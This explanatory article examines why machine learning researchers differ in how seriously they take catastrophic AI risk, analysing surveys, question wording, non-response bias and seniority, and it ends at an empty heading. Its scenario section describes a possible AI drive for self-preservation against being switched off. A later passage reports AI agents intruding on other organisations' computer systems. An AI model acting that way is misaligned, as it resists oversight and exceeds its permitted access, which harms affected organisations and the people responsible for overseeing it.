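# What determines whether machine learning researchers take catastrophic AI risk seriously

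## What does it mean for a researcher to take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the subset that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most modern AI uses machine learning (ML), in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a person. The people who do or publish ML research disagree sharply about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, drawn partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The list gives 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun.

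All three can read the same papers, so it is hard to attribute a gap of a thousandfold or more to technical evidence alone. Other possible explanations include a researcher's seniority, subfield, reading, employer and colleagues, and current events. Testing any of them requires a measure of concern, and the literature uses several. Some surveyors ask researchers for a probability and others ask for their greatest worry, while journalists count signatures and resignations. The same researcher can look alarmed on one of these measures and calm on another.

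### The scenarios

Most of the argument concerns loss of control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, and in this scenario alignment fails in a system too capable for people to correct or switch off. Safety researchers often add the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that staying switched on and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a drive for self-preservation could appear without anyone designing it in. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, would leave people less time to notice and react. The Chinese journalist 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reported an estimate by Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors that full automation of AI research could, in an extreme case, compress a year of today's progress into about five weeks. Other scenarios involve people using AI to cause harm.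 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about dangerous groups who use AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian rulers who use it to control their populations.

Studies differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave their judgements over several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. A financial crash could pass the second threshold without killing anybody. The same expert could therefore rate "catastrophe" as likely in that study and extinction as very unlikely in another.

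### From the margin to the centre

Alan Turing and other founders of computer science speculated about machines with human-like intelligence. Before 2015, most writing on how such machines might cause a disaster came from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and small organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. A few established computer scientists also contributed, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who summarised the alignment problem in 2014 by saying that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". Expert surveys were also rare. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists three from before 2015 and six from 2016 to 2019.

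The subject entered the technical literature soon afterwards. In 2016 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, helped write a paper on AI safety that Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, calls influential. In an early survey cited by *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority. By 2023 the figure in a similar survey was 70%. That year, the year after ChatGPT launched, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

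By 2026 ML researchers found the question of catastrophic AI risk hard to avoid, though they still disagreed about it. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had a workshop on recursive self-improvement. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reported that 20 of 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In October 2026, Hinton said that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to think one might happen soon.

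### Five meanings

The most familiar way to measure researchers' concern is to ask them for a probability. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally lasting loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. An answer like this shows what a researcher believes will happen, but not how they feel about it or what they do about it. One researcher may find a 5% chance of extinction intolerable, while another may accept it in exchange for curing diseases.

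A second measure is how high catastrophe ranks among a person's worries. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. They present the low figure as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks. They also object to the probability question, arguing that it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides their uncertainty.

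That objection has force, since people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects. But how highly someone ranks a worry doesn't show how probable they think it is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, and who thinks that misinformation is certain and already here, can name misinformation as their top worry without contradiction. A worry that came a close second would usually go unrecorded. The median of 5% and the share of 3% answer different questions, so they are not conflicting findings about how worried the field is.

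Researchers can also take catastrophic risk seriously by believing that the field ought to care about it, whatever the odds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate the statement "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 77% agreed. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the experts accepted both. Respondents from industry leaned towards agreement with each, averaging 3.7 on the first and 3.6 on the second, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. The two views are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still warrant concern. The sample is small and only one in ten of the people invited took part, so the percentages are a rough guide to the profession, but the overlap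 among respondents does not depend on the sample being representative.

Supporting policy is a further step. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a speed slower than the current one and 38% chose a faster one. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers can act on such views by signing a public statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research, without requesting a slowdown itself.

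Researchers' policy views don't always follow from their beliefs about risk. A researcher may fear extinction but oppose a slowdown as unenforceable, or think extinction absurd but want a slowdown to protect jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues found a hint of this at the group level. Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also much more likely to say that AI should advance as quickly as possible. Those who worry and those who want rapid progress may be different people within that group, but a belief in very powerful AI apparently encourages both attitudes.

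Finally, taking the risk seriously can mean acting on it, through what a researcher works on, refuses to work on, or gives up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what Coxon saw as a race towards systems that people might be unable to control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, posted in support. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Both were alarmed, but Coxon left while Hubinger was running the team whose job is to reduce the danger. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, but continues to build ever more capable models.

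A company may sincerely worry about catastrophic AI risk and still keep developing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that this may be a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that stops alone gives up its position while its rivals carry on. Money and ambition would produce the same behaviour, so an outsider cannot confidently infer a company's beliefs from its conduct.

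Two invented researchers show how far the five meanings can come apart.

| Meaning | Question or act | Researcher A, at a frontier lab | Researcher B, at a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chance that AI causes extinction | 15% | 1% |
| Rank | Greatest worry about AI | Loss of control | Misinformation |
| Duty of the field | Should technical researchers be concerned? | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | Should frontier development slow down? | No, rivals would carry on | Yes, society needs time to adapt |
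| Conduct | Daily work | Trains larger models | Tests models for dangerous flaws |

Someone who surveyed researchers' probability estimates would conclude that A takes catastrophic risk more seriously than B, but a colleague who looked at how the two spend their days might well conclude the opposite.

### Why groups of researchers differ

A gap between two groups on any of the five meanings can arise in four ways. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.6 on the five-point scale, close to strong disagreement, while industry staff gave it 3.6. Fewer than a dozen safety researchers answered, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but suppose the gap is real.

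Selection is one explanation: people with certain views join a field or employer, so groups differ although nobody has changed their mind. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and people tend to apply for one because they already worry about the subject. Audiences select themselves in a similar way. In a Harvard University survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60% before the event began. The comparable median among AI researchers was 5%. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the gap, but the Harvard survey also used slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later.

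Social influence changes people's views after they join a team. An engineer with no fixed opinion on catastrophic AI risk might join a product team, hear colleagues dismiss the risk for two years, and come to dismiss it too. On a safety team, the same engineer might have become more concerned.

The two groups may also have different information. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Someone who has never come across the main argument for loss of control has little reason to be persuaded by it, with or without pressure from colleagues. But worried people seek out such arguments, so knowledge can result from concern as well as cause it.

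Finally, the groups may hold the same beliefs and differ only in what they say. Industry staff might play down a danger to protect their employer or their career prospects. Safety researchers might play it up because their colleagues expect alarm and their funding depends on it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If selection explains the gap, it should already exist when people are hired, whereas if social influence does, it should widen with each year in the job. If information is responsible, the gap should narrow once both groups have read the same material. If the groups differ in what they are willing to say, the gap should shrink when answers are anonymous. Most surveyors question each person only once, so they can't test these predictions.

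Comparing researchers' views at a single point in time can be misleading. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are concerned about catastrophic risk. A lab hires 20% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the rest, perhaps because its founders talk about safety and attract applicants who care about it. The lab then has 60 concerned researchers and 70 others, so 46% of its staff are concerned, compared with 28% of the researchers outside it (240 of 870). Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that working at the lab makes people worry, even though nobody has changed their mind.

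Persuasion could produce the same mix of staff. Suppose the lab instead hires 13% of each group, which gives it 39 concerned researchers and 91 others, and colleagues then persuade 21 of the 91. Again, 60 of the 130 are concerned, but the field now has 321 concerned researchers instead of 300. Only someone who had surveyed the same 1,000 people before the hiring could detect that change.

Resignations can have the opposite effect. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, half of the lab's 60 concerned employees quit in protest but stay in the field, and the lab replaces them with unconcerned researchers from outside. The lab now has 30 concerned researchers among its 100 staff, and there are 270 among the 900 researchers elsewhere, so the share is 30% in both groups. The lab's staff appear much less concerned than before, although none of the 1,000 researchers has changed their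 mind.

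## What have repeated surveys found, and how far can they be trusted?

The best-known estimate of catastrophic AI risk from ML researchers is a median probability of 5%. It comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a small research group. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions match those of the earlier rounds, so readers can compare the answers over time.

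The 2024 results have been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer evidence in July 2025, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later description of the survey's methods, still lists them as coming. The latest detailed figures are therefore from October 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

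### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts invites researchers based on where they have published. In 2016 Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading ML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before, and 738 (17%) replied. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of the 18,459 whose invitations didn't bounce, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

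Every respondent gets one question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three published rounds.

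At the end, the team randomly gives each respondent one of three more direct questions. The general version is about the chance of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, added in 2023, limits the general one to the next 100 years. That year, Grace and colleagues found medians of 5% for the general version, 10% for loss of control and 5% for the next 100 years. The shares of respondents who answered 10% or higher were 47%, 51% and 41%, respectively.

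On the general version the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Both numbers are correct, and a small example shows how they can differ so much. Nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 40%, 80%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 149, divided by nine, or about 16.6%. The two most worried researchers account for 120 of the 149 points. If the most worried researcher had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have been about 9.9% and the median would still have been 5%.

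The real answers are skewed in the same way. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so a researcher who answers 80% raises the mean far more than a sceptic can lower it. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical researcher believes. The mean is useful for combining the answers into a single forecast that gives every researcher equal weight, but a worried minority largely determines it.

The headline figure, the median, has its own weakness. It barely moves when opinions change, because most people answer questions like these in round numbers. The median will stay at or near 5% as long as more than half of respondents say at least 5% and fewer than half say at least 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least 10%, so the median was close to rising to 10%. In 2023 only 38% did, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years.

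### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. The respondents came from universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries, according to the team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team tried sorting the written answers automatically but ended up coding them by hand. Roughly 110 people (3%) named existential risk.

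That account's answer to the question in its title, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the data allow. The UCL team established only that catastrophe is rarely the first thing that comes to a researcher's mind. That is still useful to know, because AI Impacts can't measure it by asking about extinction, which makes every respondent think about it.

The two surveys' results are fairly consistent where they overlap. UCL's respondents were positive about AI overall. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks, although four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. AI Impacts' respondents were also positive, with 68% in 2023 thinking that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A person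 with those views could consistently tell the UCL team that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and tell AI Impacts that it might end in disaster.

The ranking of worries is similar too. Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of their 2023 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. If asked for a single greatest worry, many of these respondents would probably have named misinformation. The median probability of extinction in the same sample was 5%. About 55% of respondents also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

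The example of nine researchers shows how the median can be 5% even if only a small share name extinction as the greatest worry. Perhaps only the one who said 80% would name it, or perhaps none would, but the median would be 5% in either case.

### Other surveys

Grace and colleagues review several other surveys that asked about catastrophe in different ways. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 conference authors to divide 100% among the same five kinds of outcome, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The same year, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record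 of predicting world events, for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

Two surveys from around the time of UCL's provide context, though neither measured views on catastrophic risk. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who holds that view may see catastrophe as remote even while accepting that AGI would be dangerous. This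 is one reason to be careful with AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence, which respondents are told to assume will exist.

| Survey | Who answered | Share of those approached | Question about risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median 5% |
| Zhang, 2019 | 524 authors from two conferences | 20% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median 2% |
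| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 17% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% said at least 10% |
| Michael, 2022 | 327 language-processing researchers | 5% | Is a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% said at least 10% |
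| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the same authors | 15% (whole survey) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% said at least 10% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 researchers | 4% | Greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |

Most recently, Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress. Support for a slowdown may have risen sharply, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and offered no option to stop, and only 5% chose the slowest option, "much slower". A percentage of AI researchers also means little without the sample size, recruitment method and exact question. The newer figure is weak evidence that opinion about policy has changed, and it is not evidence of how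 likely researchers now think a catastrophe is.

### How much the wording matters

A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by how a question is worded or ordered. AI Impacts' data contain a clear example. One question asked how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction, and another asked how likely extinction is to result from people losing control of AI. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. The same thing happened in 2022. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, so it feels more likely.

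Answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. The team asked some people how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of existing, and the combined answer was 17 years. It asked others how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047 but not all occupations until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

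Grace and colleagues disclose all this and conclude that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to the future. The more troubling implication for anyone studying researchers' beliefs is that many researchers may not have a settled number in mind, and instead come up with one when asked, influenced by the question. A difference of five percentage points between two surveys with different wording is therefore not good evidence that the two sets of researchers disagree.

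Karger and colleagues found by far the largest effect of question wording, among members of the public with college degrees. They gave some participants examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than with an ordinary percentage question. If ML researchers reacted the same way, a median estimate of 5% would fall to almost zero.

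AI Impacts doubts that they would. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to express a tiny fraction. Nobody has shown, either, that people give better answers after considering examples such as lightning. These are good reasons to believe that researchers who say 5% mean something much larger than one in a million, but they don't show that the same researchers would say 5% again if the examples were different. Finding out would require repeating Karger's experiment on ML researchers.

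Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the belief that AI is an existential threat and distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. One researcher regretted taking part and objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. AI Impacts points out that half of respondents rated everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction, and that the direct questions about extinction come last. Grace also defends asking for guesses, because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough answers are enough to show that this was wrong.

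The reply about the order of questions is only partly convincing, because a person who has just rated misinformation still has to put a number on extinction, perhaps for the first time. Asking about extinction without specifying a mechanism is harder to defend, but adding one creates a new problem, as the loss-of-control version shows. UCL's open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it records only their greatest worry. AI Impacts probably makes catastrophe more prominent in researchers' thinking than it usually is, while the UCL survey probably makes it less so.

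The direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% belongs to each. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. A researcher could have answered 5% while imagining that everyone survives under the permanent control of machines, so the common summary that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is too strong.

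### Who answers and who doesn't

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. It could be large in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a 15% response rate. Of those who responded, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share among the 18,459 authors invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the non-respondents would have given less than 5%, to about 94%, if they would all have given 5% or more. The answers alone cannot narrow that range, so the case for trusting the survey depends on other evidence about who took part.

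Much of that evidence concerns what people knew when they decided whether to respond. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, after a trial in which paid invitations drew noticeably more replies, and the team sent at least four reminders. People who respond for the money are less likely to be doing so to support a cause. The email did include the organisers' names and links to past surveys, so some people could have guessed that it would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. Response rates hardly varied, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

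People who disliked the questions could also have left partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022, just 73% of respondents finished. If those who quit were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 figures overstate concern, and concern fell less the following year than the surveys suggest.

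Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents, and women, highly cited authors and people in Asia were also under-represented. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, so the shortage of industry staff probably had little effect on the headline figure. The shortage matters more for judging what people at frontier labs think.

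To test whether worried people were more likely to reply, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no previous thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of fears about AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. This is strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure.

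The check doesn't account, though, for people who have thought about extinction, consider it nonsense and delete the email. Their absence would push the results up. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Based on these few replies, Grace allows that something like 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, but thinks even that is unlikely.

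As a rough calculation, if 10% of non-respondents would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other 90% would have answered as respondents did, about 53% of the 18,459 authors would give at least 5%. The median would still be 5%. But if 48% of all non-respondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%. A ten-point difference between people who answer a survey and people who don't would not be surprising.

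The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is much more reliable than the exact median. Non-response bias would have to be implausibly strong for that group not to exist. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, more than a fifth of the field would still do so.

Similar doubts apply with more force to the UCL survey. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey and so isn't a neutral judge, notes that only 4% of the people UCL invited responded. It adds that the UCL team chose whom to invite by a method outsiders can't inspect, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and doesn't seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The sample is 53% larger than AI Impacts', but if the people who reply have unusual views, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of those views.

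Critics also worry about funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on existential risk, supported the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American connects the project to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the funding then obliged it to bias the results.

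That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but sponsorship can affect a survey's results without any dishonesty. People who worry about extinction ask about extinction, while people who think the topic gets too much attention, like the UCL team, ask a question that respondents can answer with other worries instead. Each team then publicises the figure its question was suited to produce. AI Impacts has at least released its anonymised data and full questionnaire, so readers can check the analysis.

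### Why a new sample cannot show that people changed their minds

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than about four or five points. The two groups of respondents therefore did differ, but this doesn't show that any individual researcher became less worried.

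For each survey, AI Impacts draws a new sample from people who published at particular venues in the previous year. In a fast-growing field that population changes quickly, as students publish their first papers and older researchers move into management or stop publishing. If half of the 2023 population were new since 2022, the share putting the risk at 10% or more could fall from 48% to 38% without anyone changing their mind. This would happen if the share stayed at 48% among established researchers and was 28% among newcomers. The wider choice of venues in 2023 is a less likely cause of the fall, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to the full sample's. The many unfinished questionnaires in 2022 may also have contributed.

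A constant median of 5% since 2016 doesn't show that individual researchers held the same views for those seven years. The median could have stayed constant even if thousands of researchers had become alarmed after ChatGPT while thousands of others had decided that the fears were overblown. Surveys of this kind record the balance of opinion at each date, so they miss changes that cancel out.

Tracking how individuals' views change requires a panel, which surveys the same people more than once. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some of the researchers surveyed in 2016 the original questions about high-level machine intelligence again. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of such machines moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant, and it concerned timing rather than danger. The Delphi study of 272 experts also questioned the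 same people over several rounds, but Delphi studies show participants one another's answers so that they can reconsider, so any change reflects that process as well as outside events.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sends regular questions to the same few hundred experts over several years. Because it follows the same people, the panel can distinguish changes in experts' opinions from changes in who works in the field. However, people drop out, perhaps because they have lost interest in the subject, and those who stay may think harder about AI than they would have without the repeated questions.

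## Do seniority, gender or country predict concern?

The best evidence about which researchers worry comes from comparing groups within a single survey, such as newcomers with veterans or women with men, because no panel has yet followed the same researchers for several years. These groups' views on catastrophic risk mostly show small or uncertain differences. The groups differ most clearly on other questions, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much algorithmic bias matters.

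### Career stage

Grace and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown by seniority, using AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They calculated what share of each group gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group | Share giving at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
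| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Concern falls steadily with years in the field, so Grace and colleagues may be too dismissive when they conclude that seniority had little effect. Their conclusion is fair for citations and PhD dates, where every group is within five percentage points of the overall figure.

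The table also understates that decline because its groups overlap. Someone with 25 years' experience counts in all three experience rows and in the total. On a related question, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. If about half of all respondents therefore belong in the five-year row, roughly 61% of the other half must see a 5% chance of disaster to bring the total to 57.8%. Respondents with at least 20 years' experience would then be about 13 points less likely than newcomers to see that chance.

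This gap could easily be due to chance. The breakdown doesn't include group sizes or significance tests, and the team had data for only 208 people when it compared forecasts by time in the field. If the 20-year group had 40 members, its true figure could plausibly be 15 points higher or lower than 48%. Even if the figures are accurate, nearly half of the least worried group gave disaster at least a 5% chance.

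The gap may have more to do with staying in one speciality than with age, although these samples are too small to settle it. People who started a PhD by 2003 had also been in research for about two decades by 2023, but 54.7% of them gave at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years in their current field.

Other surveyors have tested seniority only against forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, or have not tested it at all. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts of human-level AI from the 2019 survey of conference authors. Among 289 respondents, neither citations nor years since a first degree made a significant difference to those forecasts. Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on forecasts of this kind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung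 and colleagues, 2021), also based on the 2019 survey, covers how important researchers consider various AI issues and how much priority they would give safety research. Its statistical models for those questions include gender, country and employer, but not career stage. At UCL, O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' greatest worries across five characteristics and attitudes, which did not include seniority.

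Senior researchers are also less likely to answer surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations among non-respondents. In a 2019 survey, a third of respondents were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. In a 2023 survey, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author. Weighting the responses to correct for this would barely change the 2023 survey's headline results, because the highly cited authors who took part answered much like everyone else.

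### Do old scientists resist new ideas?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this claim, known as Planck's principle, applied to catastrophic AI risk, the oldest researchers would be the last to take the idea seriously.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in *Planck's Principle*, a 1978 paper in *Science*. They studied whether and when 67 British scientists, all adults when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, accepted that species evolve. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted it, a correlation of about 0.3 at most. Among the scientists who changed their minds, the older ones took no longer than the younger.

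In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens to a research area when its leader dies. They compared the areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leaders lived on. After a death, the leader's former collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders who had never worked with the leader published about 8% more. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

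Only Hull and colleagues measured belief, so their study is the closer parallel to surveys about AI risk. It found a weak tendency for holdouts to be older, which resembles the modest decline with experience in AI Impacts' data. The comparison is limited because AI researchers are judging a forecast, while Darwin's readers were judging a theory about the past for which evidence was accumulating. Planck was also describing ideas that turned out to be true, so if older researchers doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, their age doesn't show that they are wrong.

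Azoulay and colleagues measured publications, and the pattern they found could arise without anyone changing their mind. Their study is instead relevant to whether eminent people influence what others work on. A famous sceptic might discourage newcomers from safety research, and a famous worrier might attract them, without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Why seniority could work in both directions

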